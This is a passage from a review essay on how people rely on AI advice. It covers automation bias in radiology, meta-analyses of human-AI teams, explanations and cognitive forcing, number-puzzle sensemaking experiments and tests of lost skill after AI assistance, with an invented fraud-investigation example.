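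People with access to the chatbot were also more confident. In the first experiment, their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and it did not fall significantly for those who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the third, people were as confident after wrong advice as after correct advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persists when the advice is wrong and researchers pay participants for accuracy. This reluctance may matter more for sensemaking than the wrong answers, since an investigator who admits she doesn't know what is going on will probably open another record.

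Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors. In the first experiment, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. These are correlations, and short trick puzzles are not representative of human reasoning. However, most adults could check the answers with a pencil, so the participants who accepted wrong answers had the means to catch them.

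### Physicians and wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. People make errors of commission when they act on a system's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss something because the system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist may order a biopsy because the software marked healthy tissue, or miss a tumour because the software did not mark it.

The best evidence that software helps radiologists comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial and one of nine studies that *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each one. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 74% to 81%,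 and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Such a trial measures the total effect of correct and incorrect advice together, so it doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists would have found if the software had not missed them. Laboratory experiments address this by controlling the advice. In the studies that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In a separate trial, a model's errors misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez considers all of this weaker evidence than the screening trial because it comes from single studies or from designs with important limits. A reading experiment with many deliberately inserted errors can show that physicians are vulnerable, but it can't show how common such errors are in a clinic, where the software is wrong less often.

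The better-known result with language models points the other way. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model alone scored 92%, so physicians with access gained only 2 of the 18 points between unaided physicians and the model. They may have rejected correct suggestions, or they may never have asked the questions that would have produced them. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, and a hospital would respond to each differently.

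Taken together, the medical results don't show physicians either blindly following advice or stubbornly rejecting it. Detection software marks the image the radiologist is already looking at, so she receives its advice with almost no effort, while a chatbot's help depends on what the physician asks and how much of the reply she reads.

### Do people and systems do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI system alone, and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

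The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered more than the type of task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

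One experiment in the collection shows this with the same interface and equally accurate systems:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. A rough calculation supports this. If the errors of people and AI were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People working with the AI achieved most of the possible gain on the birds. Their own accuracy on the reviews was close to chance, so they had almost no basis for choosing between their answer and the system's, and they were less accurate than the system alone.

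This is a problem for the usual argument that a person should stay in charge because she will catch the system's mistakes. She does that best when the system is weaker than she is, but the bank has the least reason to buy such a system.

An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI, which the earlier collection mostly did not. It drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found nearly the same thing. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, since most experiments never measured the AI alone. An employer therefore can't use most of this literature to judge whether adding a person improves on the AI's own performance, only whether adding AI improves on the person's.

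AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the update, and the three researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step as what they call a sanity check. The researchers also found signs that small studies with large gains may inflate the 0.53 figure. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement makes the general pattern more believable than either would alone. But the results of individual experiments varied enormously in both, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular tool.

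To act on the comparison with "the better of the two", an organisation has to know beforehand which one is better. For some decisions, the law or common decency requires a person regardless of the scores, so the relevant number is the gain over people alone. Employers who are free to choose should be more concerned by the negative figure.

### When following the system is rational

Anyone who follows an advisor will sometimes repeat the advisor's mistakes, but that is no reason to reject advice that is usually right. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy available. If the experiments show only this kind of deference, "cognitive surrender" is an unflattering name for sensible behaviour.

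In the hundred cases, when the investigator and the system disagree, the system is right in 20 and she is right in 10. If she knows nothing else about a case, she should always switch to the system's answer, which would give her 80 correct answers. She should keep her own answer only if she has evidence that is more than twice as likely to appear when she is right as when the system is. Suppose the login records contain something odd in 8 of the 10 cases where she is right and in 2 of the 20 where the system is. If she keeps her answer in those 10 odd cases and switches in the other 20, she gets 86 right.

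Rational deference requires following the system most of the time and making exceptions for good reasons. Accepting a wrong answer is a bias only when the person had contrary evidence, or could easily have got it, and gave it too little weight. An error planted in the system's advice is therefore most informative when the evidence against it is on the screen and people without the system use that evidence successfully.

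By this test, the participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments relied on the advice more than was sensible, though "surrender" may be too strong a word. They could check the puzzles themselves, and people working alone solved almost half of them. When pay and feedback gave participants a reason to check, they rejected far more of the wrong answers and followed slightly more of the correct ones, so they could evidently tell the two apart but had not been bothering to.

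A volunteer with nothing at stake can be rational not to check the answer, because they had reason to expect a well-known chatbot to solve a short puzzle. Shaw and Nave argue that the feedback in the third experiment should have corrected this expectation, and people still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. But participants had only seven questions to learn that the chatbot was unreliable, and because they were given pay and feedback together, the experiment can't separate the effect of caring more from the effect of trusting less. Researchers could run a stricter test by telling people the system's true accuracy at the start and varying it between groups. People who defer rationally should follow a system that is right 90% of the time much more than one that is right 60% of the time, and should check more when checking is easy or a mistake would have serious consequences.

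A choice that is rational for an employee may also be bad for the firm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model of a worker whose employer judges his skill partly by comparing his forecasts with an algorithm's. If he always agrees with the algorithm, he gives the employer no reason to think he is skilled. In the model he therefore overrides it even when his own information is worse, which makes the forecasts less accurate. A bank that saw this pattern might train its investigators to trust the software, even though the problem was how the bank assessed them.

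The experiments described here support the weaker part of H1, that people move towards advice even when it is wrong. People who could consult a chatbot that gave wrong answers did clearly worse than people with no chatbot, and H1 would have failed if the two groups had performed alike. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether advice influences people more when they see it first. Such evidence would help to separate bias from reasonable trust. Logg and colleagues always asked for a first estimate before giving advice, and Shaw and Nave let participants open the chat whenever they liked. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure and only 4 showed the advice together with the task (some did both). Most research on reliance has therefore tested people who had already committed to an answer. If H1 is right, this research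 underestimates how much a score influences workers who see it before anything else.

### Explanations and enforced thinking

Designers have mostly tried to reduce overreliance by showing people the reasons behind a system's answer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the system's confidence made a significant difference on average. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many other ways.

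Even if the gain is real, explanations may not be helping people catch errors. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect output alike, though in some conditions they reduced overreliance. Suppose that a persuasive paragraph leads the investigator to switch to the system's answer in 19 of the 20 cases where only the system is right, and in 8 of the 10 where only she is right. She now gets 81 right instead of 79. Her score has improved because she follows the system more often, which would leave her worse protected if the system deteriorated.

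People care about the reasons for advice separately from its conclusion. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The researchers first used a questionnaire about each participant's values to work out which option those values favoured. Three AI advisors then replied. The first recommended that option for reasons that appealed to the participant's values, the second recommended it for different reasons, and the third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite. Participants said they would consult the third advisor in 40% of the choices and each of the others in about 30%.

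This suggests that people who want advice aren't just looking for agreement. The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, and the share who wanted none of the advisors rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for acting on the participant's behalf. But the dilemmas have no right answers, so the experiment measures preference, not overreliance. A participant may also have wanted the option that the questionnaire classed as uncongenial to her. A useful and slightly worrying implication for decision support is that people may welcome an uncongenial conclusion, correct or not, if it comes with the right kind of reasons.

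Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before they see or accept advice. A system might withhold its answer until users have entered their own, or ask them questions about the advice before they can proceed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used prompts about the assumptions behind an AI-written plan and about what might happen if circumstances changed. The prompts had no correct answers because they were meant to make people reflect.

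These steps take effort that users often prefer to avoid. *PaperTrail* tested an interface for questions about scholarly papers that required users to compare a language model's claims with the evidence for them. Users still saw too little benefit in checking to justify the effort. The paper also cites studies in which forcing users to engage with explanations made them less satisfied, and others in which people under time pressure kept deferring to the system. In Raees and Papangelis's review of a range of interventions, 7 studies reported that the intervention improved appropriate reliance, 5 reported that it made reliance less appropriate, and 6 reported no clear effect. Nearly all participants were novices.

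One would expect mixed results if thinking harder makes people more attached to their own answers, including the wrong ones. Suppose the bank makes the investigator write down her view and her reasons before she sees the system's answer. She now gives up a right answer in 3 of 10 cases instead of 6, so her overreliance has halved. But she also accepts 12 of the system's 20 corrections instead of 15, so she still finishes with 79 right answers, and measuring only overreliance would make the change look like a success.

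The extra step also takes time on every case, including the 70 in which she and the system agreed from the start. After she records her own answer, the software could prompt her to think further only when the two answers differ, which would limit the time spent on further thought to 30 cases. She would get no prompt in the 10 cases where both are wrong, because their answers agree.

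## Experiments on how people build an explanation

In most experiments on advice, researchers supply the evidence and participants only pick an answer. An investigator must first choose which records to open, think of explanations that would fit them, and at some point stop looking. H2 predicts that people who use a decision support system consider fewer explanations and less evidence. Few experiments measure this process directly, because answers are much easier to count than the ideas people considered before reaching them.

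### A suggestion that breaks the rule

Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, tested what people do when a system gives them an unexpected answer without reasons. In their first experiment, participants solved four puzzles by filling in the missing numbers in a series and explaining the pattern. In the first two puzzles the numbers always rose, and participants learned that their answers were correct. They therefore came to expect rising numbers, and this expectation became their frame for the rest of the task. The third puzzle also fitted this rule, but half the participants received a false message that their answer was wrong.

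The fourth puzzle, 4, 12, blank, 28, blank, was the real test. An obvious solution is 20 and 36, which makes each number eight more than the last. Half of the participants could press a button to see a suggestion from an AI tool, which the instructions described as 70% accurate in earlier tests. The tool proposed 40 and 36. This breaks the rule of rising numbers, since 40 would come before 28, although a less obvious pattern does produce it. Participants were told that a correct answer would earn a bonus, but only half of it if they couldn't explain the answer, which gave them a reason not to copy the tool blindly.

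The table shows what the 93 people who opened the suggestion did with it. The counts are calculated from the percentages and odds ratios that di Prisco and Dello Russo published.

| Response to the suggestion | Third answer "right" (41 people) | Third answer "wrong" (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected it with little or no thought | 22 (54%) | 9 (17%) |
| Tried to explain it, then rejected it | 12 (29%) | 23 (44%) |
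| Accepted it without being able to explain it | 6 (15%) | 18 (35%) |
| Accepted it and could explain it | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) |

People whose rule still seemed to work mostly dismissed the suggestion, accepting it in 17% of cases. Those whose rule had apparently just failed were more likely to study the suggestion, and they accepted it in 38% of cases. Their odds of accepting it were about three times as high, but because there were so few people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.1.

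Di Prisco and Dello Russo left out another 39 people who had access to the suggestion but never opened it. The remaining group contains more people with a "wrong" third answer than with a "right" one, which hints that people with an intact rule were less inclined to open the suggestion. If so, the table understates the difference between the groups.

Accepting the suggestion more readily after a failure may be reasonable. Someone who has solved three puzzles out of three has good reason to trust her own rule over a tool that is right 70% of the time. If a false message then leads her to believe she solved only two, she has evidence against her rule, and her apparent record of 67% is slightly worse than the tool's. Acceptance rates therefore can't show whether her reasoning got worse, and the researchers examined the reasoning itself in their second experiment.

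### From solving the puzzle to justifying the answer

Fifty management students practised thinking aloud on multiplication problems, then did the same while solving the same puzzles. This time everybody saw the suggestion as soon as the fourth puzzle appeared. Two coders independently labelled each stretch of speech by what the student was doing, such as looking for their own solution or trying to explain the tool's, and their labels agreed 95% of the time. The researchers then added up how long each student spent on each activity. They also interviewed the students afterwards, because people sometimes fall silent when they think hard.

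Students who were told their third answer was wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the tool's suggested answer, while the others spent 41. No other activity differed significantly between the two groups, so the feedback led students to spend more time on the tool's answer but not to search more widely.

Eleven students accepted the suggestion. Seven of them had worked only on the suggestion after seeing it, and most of these seven never found an explanation for it. Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting", in which a person stops asking which numbers complete the series and starts asking why the tool's numbers are right. One student described having to focus mainly on "justifying the artificial intelligence's answer" instead of looking for an independent solution.

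This is different from ordinary reframing, in which a person changes her explanation but keeps the same question. If the fraud investigator reads "account takeover" and spends the afternoon working out how the thief could have got the customer's phone, she may be thorough, but she is no longer asking what happened to the customer.

The experiment doesn't show that pivoting causes acceptance. A student who has spent all her time on the tool's answer has no other answer to submit, so she is almost bound to accept it. She may also have fixed on the suggestion because she was already inclined to trust it. In the interviews and recordings, students' anxiety after the bad news, doubts about their own skill and general attitudes to AI all seemed to matter. Some students benefited from the effort, because they found new patterns of their own while trying to explain the tool's.

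The recordings also show that "unengaged" poorly describes some of the people given that label. Of the six students who accepted the suggestion without understanding it, one copied it straight away, and the other five had tried to explain it and failed. Telling those five to think harder about the tool's output would be asking for more of what they had already done.

### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

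In the third experiment, all 163 participants received the false message about the third puzzle, but the researchers varied the suggestion. One version was 16 and 44, which makes each number the sum of the two before it and keeps the series rising. Another was 40 and 36, as before, and a third was 48 and 36, which fits no pattern. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched any possible pattern. The acceptance rates below are calculated from their odds ratios.

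| Suggestion | Accepted it | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.7% | 75 seconds |
| 16 and 44 (fits the rising rule) | 48% | 90% | 88 seconds |
| 40 and 36 (valid, breaks the rule) | 23% | 100% | 107 seconds |
| 48 and 36 (fits no pattern) | 30% | 65% | 118 seconds |

The impossible suggestion lowered the share of correct answers by about 25 percentage points, nearly all of it because people copied the tool. Of the 40 people in that group, 14 were wrong, and 12 of those 14 had given the tool's answer. Anyone who copied 40 and 36 was automatically correct, so the perfect score in the row above is less impressive than it looks.

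The people who did worst also took the longest. In the first experiment, too, those with a suggestion spent 110 seconds on the puzzle and those without one spent 69. Theories based on saving effort would predict the opposite, since copying a suggestion is quick. This is a problem for researchers who treat time on a case as a sign of careful checking, because an investigator may spend a long time on a file either comparing explanations or trying to make the one on her screen work.

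Everyone in the third experiment believed that their rule had failed, so the experiment can't show whether people whose rule still seemed to work would have resisted the impossible answer better. The first experiment suggests that they would have. If this also holds outside the laboratory, it is a problem, because people's explanations tend to fail in unusual situations, and the past records used to train a model probably include few of those. Di Prisco and Dello Russo give the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. According to the research they cite, wrong indications from the flight directors, which show pilots how to steer, disrupted the crew's reasoning, although the pilots had been trained to disregard these instruments when speed readings were unreliable.

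The researchers expect the effect to be stronger at work than in their puzzles, because a real situation gives people more room to invent a story that makes a wrong suggestion plausible. They may be right, but people at work also have more ways to find out that the story is false. The investigator can phone the customer, whereas thinking about a series of five numbers produces no new evidence.

### A finished answer or a page of links

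A search engine gives people who research a topic a list of pages to open and compare, while a language model gives them one text with the comparing already done. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that people who learn from such a text risk shallower knowledge because they no longer find the sources and put them together themselves.

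Across seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants in total, those who learned from a model's summary reported shallower knowledge than those who used web search. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 people evaluated advice that participants had written after their research, without knowing how the writers had researched it. The evaluators found advice based on a model's answers less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it.

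The difference between the two groups seems to come at least partly from the form in which people receive information, not just from reading different facts. It persisted in the controls Melumad describes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. In one, both groups saw identical facts. In another, both used Google, but one group got ordinary links and the other got Google's AI summary. Adding links to the model's answer did little, since only about a quarter of the users who had them opened any, according to Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which people researching with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people using a search engine but seemed to engage with the research in less depth.

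These results support the part of H2 about evidence. But PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that Melumad and Yun's participants were paid the same however good their advice was. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, pay and feedback together roughly doubled how often people rejected a chatbot's wrong answers, so people whose conclusions will affect them may read more than volunteers do. Reported depth is also a weak measure of what someone could explain a month later. A person who has read six conflicting web pages might feel that she knows the subject well, or might feel more confused than someone who has read one tidy summary.

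There is some evidence against narrowing. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that associate language models with more individual exploration and a change in which parts of the web receive attention. The models may not have caused the exploration, since curious people may have adopted them first. The findings could also be compatible with narrowing, because a person who gets each answer in ten seconds may ask about many more things and look less closely at each. The fraud investigator might use a chatbot to learn about five kinds of scam that she had never considered, and still not open the login records.

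### More explanations, fewer facts

What a summary contains partly determines whether it narrows its reader's thinking. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM* (Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty, 2026) compares analyses of the same ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers without special training had produced one set for a 2019 study. GPT-4 produced the others, once when asked for a whole analysis and once when led through it step by step. The researchers checked the results against an answer key with 15 hypotheses and a list of relevant facts, and recorded whether each item was complete or lacked details.

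| Producer | Key facts covered | Hypotheses covered (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 17 (all complete) | 4 (all complete) |
| GPT-4, whole analysis | 6 (none complete) | 10 (6 complete) |
| GPT-4, step by step | 9 (5 complete) | 3 (all complete) |

For example, the complete version in the answer key is that one person deposited cheques drawn on a specific account that another man held at a bank in Springfield. One analysis reduced this to "financial ties" between the two. This is true and may be enough to suggest a plot, but an analyst can't check it because it leaves out the account she could ask the bank about.

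Li and colleagues suggest that people might collect the facts and let a model propose explanations, or start from the model's broad analysis and question it. The table supports this division of labour less than it appears to. The crowd's procedure also broke the task into steps, so the fairest comparison is with the step-by-step model, which covered fewer facts than the crowd and almost the same number of hypotheses. When GPT-4 wrote a whole analysis, it may have produced ten hypotheses because it didn't have to follow the steps. It also wasn't asked to list its facts, which probably lowered its score for them. The experiment used only one set of documents, so it doesn't show how the crowd or the model would do on others.

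More importantly for H2, the study compares producers of analyses and does not measure how an analysis affects the person who reads it. Nobody read GPT-4's ten hypotheses and then tried to solve the case. A reader might consider more explanations than the crowd did, because she would start with ten. She might also adopt the most fluent one, since she would have few facts to rule it out.

### Building the argument oneself

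Software can also organise evidence without drawing the conclusion. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a set of documents and sorts their contents into the parts of an argument, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme. The parts include claims, the evidence for them, the often unstated assumptions that make the evidence relevant, and the conditions under which a claim would fail. The user arranges these parts on a screen and can ask a language model to suggest more, which are added only if the user accepts them.

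The researchers showed the system to four experts (a data analyst at a consultancy, a business executive, an attorney and an immunologist) in sessions of about an hour. All four recognised the parts of an argument from their own work and liked being able to challenge one piece of evidence without rejecting a whole answer. They were glad to delegate searching and organising, but the analyst had a reservation about delegating the arranging of documents, describing that task as "my way of learning to understand those documents".

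If this is right, clerical work can't be fully separated from thinking. The analyst collects fragments in a notebook and comes to understand them by gradually connecting them. Given a finished diagram, the analyst would see the same structure on the screen but might remember less of it. Melumad and Yun explain their results in a similar way, and Bainbridge likewise argues that operators come to know a plant by running it. Vink and colleagues conclude that designers should distinguish work that is only a burden from work that builds understanding, and suggest that a system might reveal or propose a structure bit by bit.

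The evidence for this is thin. Four people from the researchers' own networks watched a guided demonstration, and one of them described how he or she learns, which people do not always judge well. The attorney's similar objection was more about autonomy than understanding, and lawyers who value that autonomy would probably object to a rigid tool even if it taught them a lot. To settle the question, researchers could give half of a group a finished argument map and have the other half build one from the same documents, then take the maps away and ask everyone what would follow if a key document turned out to be false.

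### Evidence for and against the user's own explanation

If a ready-made answer encourages people to justify it, a designer could leave the answer out. The user states the explanations she is considering, and the system returns the evidence for and against each. This keeps her attention on the original question and gives her no recommendation to defend. It also draws on information she has and the system lacks, such as how evasive a customer sounded on the phone.

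GroundWork has a version of this. It lists pieces of evidence in rows and rival claims in columns, and marks whether each piece supports or weakens each claim. The layout comes from Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence analysts use. The software puts the most diagnostic evidence at the top, meaning the evidence that best separates the claims. One way to measure this is to ask how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under the other. With invented figures, the retired man's case might look like this:

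| Evidence | Probability if a thief has the password | Probability if a swindler is persuading him | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payee | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Four payments in two days | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| His own phone, at home, at his usual hours | 5% | 95% | 19 |

Suppose the investigator starts out thinking a thief is three times as likely as a swindler. The first two rows have a ratio of 1, so they don't change those odds, however many similar rows the system adds. The third row multiplies the odds of a swindler by 19, from 1:3 to 19:3, which is a probability of 86%. A summary of the payments as "consistent with account takeover" can be accurate even if it is based entirely on rows with a ratio of 1.

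Vink and colleagues apply the same approach to the real question of whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence in five public reports fit both answers equally well. The analyst in this scenario concludes that the reports don't settle the question and notes which developments would, whereas a system built to recommend an answer would have had to pick one.

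This approach also has a weakness, because it depends on the user having the right explanation in mind, or at least a rival to the wrong one. In the Kosovo exercise, where hardly anyone thought of the students' families, a system that tested people's own ideas would mostly have helped them compare wrong explanations. Novices need suggestions most, so a tool for them would probably also have to suggest some explanations of its own.

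Labels such as "supports" can also mislead. In another scenario, about a cancer drug, the software found sixteen pieces of evidence that the drug helps patients and four that it doesn't. Twelve of the sixteen came from studies in mice, and the clinical trial in patients had failed. The experts made the same point about their own fields. The attorney said one Supreme Court decision can outweigh any number of lower-court rulings.

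People working with a system that outperforms them already tend to do worse than the system alone, and hypothesis-driven support could widen that gap because it withholds the system's recommendation. This kind of support makes most sense where the user has information that the system lacks, or where the system is least reliable.

Vink and colleagues did not measure whether their system leads to better conclusions, so their scenarios only illustrate how it could. *Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) reports an earlier, related experiment on the timing of advice, with evaluators who study recordings of people using a product to find problems in its design. When an AI assistant offered suggestions before the evaluators had done their own analysis, it triggered confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for an idea one already has. Suggestions that came afterwards helped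 the evaluators check their work. This is some of the evidence on timing that H1 needs, though Wang and Kuang summarise it without figures. It also supports asking for the user's own explanation first, whatever the system does next.

### Do users of one system converge?

Di Prisco and Dello Russo's results bear on H6, the prediction that users of one system come to share interpretations and errors, although they weren't studying groups. In their first experiment, 27 of the 93 people who saw 40 and 36 as a suggestion submitted it, while nobody in the control group came up with it. In the third experiment, 12 of the 40 people in a group given a suggestion gave the same impossible answer. The chance that two randomly chosen members of that group both gave this answer is about 8%. In the group without a suggestion, the chance that two members gave the same wrong answer is below 1%, even if all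 of that group's mistakes had been identical.

The errors overlapped far more among people with the tool, as H6 predicts. But the experiment guaranteed that everyone in a group saw the same suggestion for the same puzzle. Users of a real language model phrase their questions differently and may get different answers. Convergence is also not always harmful. Almost half of the people who saw 16 and 44 submitted it, and it was correct. Convergence becomes a problem when an organisation counts these people's agreement as confirmation. If twelve investigators suspect an account takeover after reading the same summary, their agreement may be no better evidence than the summary, though it would be good evidence if they had reached it independently.

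Work on people who discuss a case together has so far consisted mostly of arguments rather than experiments. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This*, cite research on human teams in which people who received somebody else's insight too early risked focusing on it without checking how good it was. They suspect that an AI system would have the same effect, since it can offer a well-worded insight while the team is still confused. Comes (2026), in *Sensemaking AI*, argues that a system which filters and orders information also influences what people find important, so a team could converge before anyone recommends anything. Neither paper tests its prediction by comparing teams with and without a system.

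Wang and Kuang propose using the model to slow agreement. Their system would show a team where two members read the same passage differently, and would point out themes and outliers that don't fit the emerging view. They argue that contradicting a senior colleague is risky, and that a routine objection from the software would mean no one person has to do it. A senior analyst could also switch the model off while junior members do their first reading, so that the team has several independent interpretations to compare before it sees the model's.

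## Experiments that take the system away

A trainee who gets 85% of her fraud cases right with help from software may have learned a lot or very little. To find out, her bank needs a withdrawal test, which measures what people can do unaided after a period of assisted work.

The bank also needs a comparison group. In this invented example, it randomly chooses which trainees get the software. Every trainee takes a test without the software before and after six weeks of work.

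| Trainees | Test before | During the six weeks | Test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the software | 50% | 85% | 60% |
| Without it | 50% | 62% | 70% |

The trainees with the software learned something, since their unaided score rose by 10 points. But those without it gained 20, so the software reduced learning by 10 points. If the bank had tested only the trainees with the software, it would have concluded that the tool trains people. If it had let trainees choose, the weaker ones might have chosen the software, and their lower final scores would have been weak evidence that the software hindered learning.

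*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the wider version of this problem the "stock–formation gap". Records of AI use show much more about how people apply skills they already have than about whether newcomers are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure skill formation, but not on the scale at which people now use these systems. According to the paper, experiments so far have repeatedly found that people's later unaided ability stays flat or falls, with large differences depending on how they interact with the system. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

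### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong, and they could skip any problem.

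The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading questions, in which people compared two short, conflicting texts. While the assistant was available, its users solved more problems than the people working alone. The table shows the results for the last three problems, after the assistant was removed.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI earlier | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI earlier | Skipped: no AI |
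|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the assistant solved fewer problems and skipped more in all three experiments. Every difference was statistically significant except the one in skip rate in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is the least reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure the rest could do basic fractions. But people with the assistant could solve three by copying its answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. If none of the excluded people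 would have solved any of the last three problems, which is the most extreme case, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment. They gave everyone three easy problems before the assistant appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude, which removed 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the other. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples and later took it away, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points, or 7 points among people who had solved all three easy problems. This is better evidence of harm than the first experiment, but the harm is much smaller.

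The kind of harm is less clear. H3 predicts that people fail to learn, or forget, how to do what a system does for them, but adults don't forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. The participants may instead have missed a chance to refresh a rusty skill. One of the three final problems also exactly repeated an earlier one, which would be easier for someone who had worked out the answer than for someone who had copied it.

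They may also have stopped trying. A skipped problem counted as unsolved, and in each experiment the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in solving. If people could have solved all the extra problems they skipped, about half of the gap in solving would reflect effort rather than skill. Pay didn't depend on how many problems they got right, so after several minutes of instant answers, some may have decided that three more fraction problems weren't worth the effort. An employee whose job depends on the answer has more reason to persist.

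Liu and colleagues consider the loss of persistence important because persistence predicts long-term learning. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder than before. People who never struggle also don't find out what they are capable of. If working alone feels harder each time people use the assistant, they will want it more the next time, as H5 predicts. But the experiments couldn't show this, because nobody could go back to the assistant. They also tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the effect would disappear by the next morning or grow with months of daily use.

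### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, participants with the assistant reported how they had used it.

| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No assistant offered | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the better results of those who asked for hints don't necessarily show that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is not. The groups may have differed from the start, even though they had done about equally well on the three easy problems. The 37 people in the table who ignored the assistant had much the same practice as the people who never had one, yet their solve rate at the end was 12 points higher. They can't have learned this from an assistant they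 didn't use. Some of the difference may be luck, since the group is small, but they were probably also more able or more determined in ways that the easy problems didn't detect. Similar differences could explain why people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers. Liu and colleagues likewise caution that these comparisons don't necessarily show cause and effect.

### A chatbot and a tutor in the classroom

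*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomized the kind of help nearly a thousand high-school pupils received while practising mathematics. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the experiment took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

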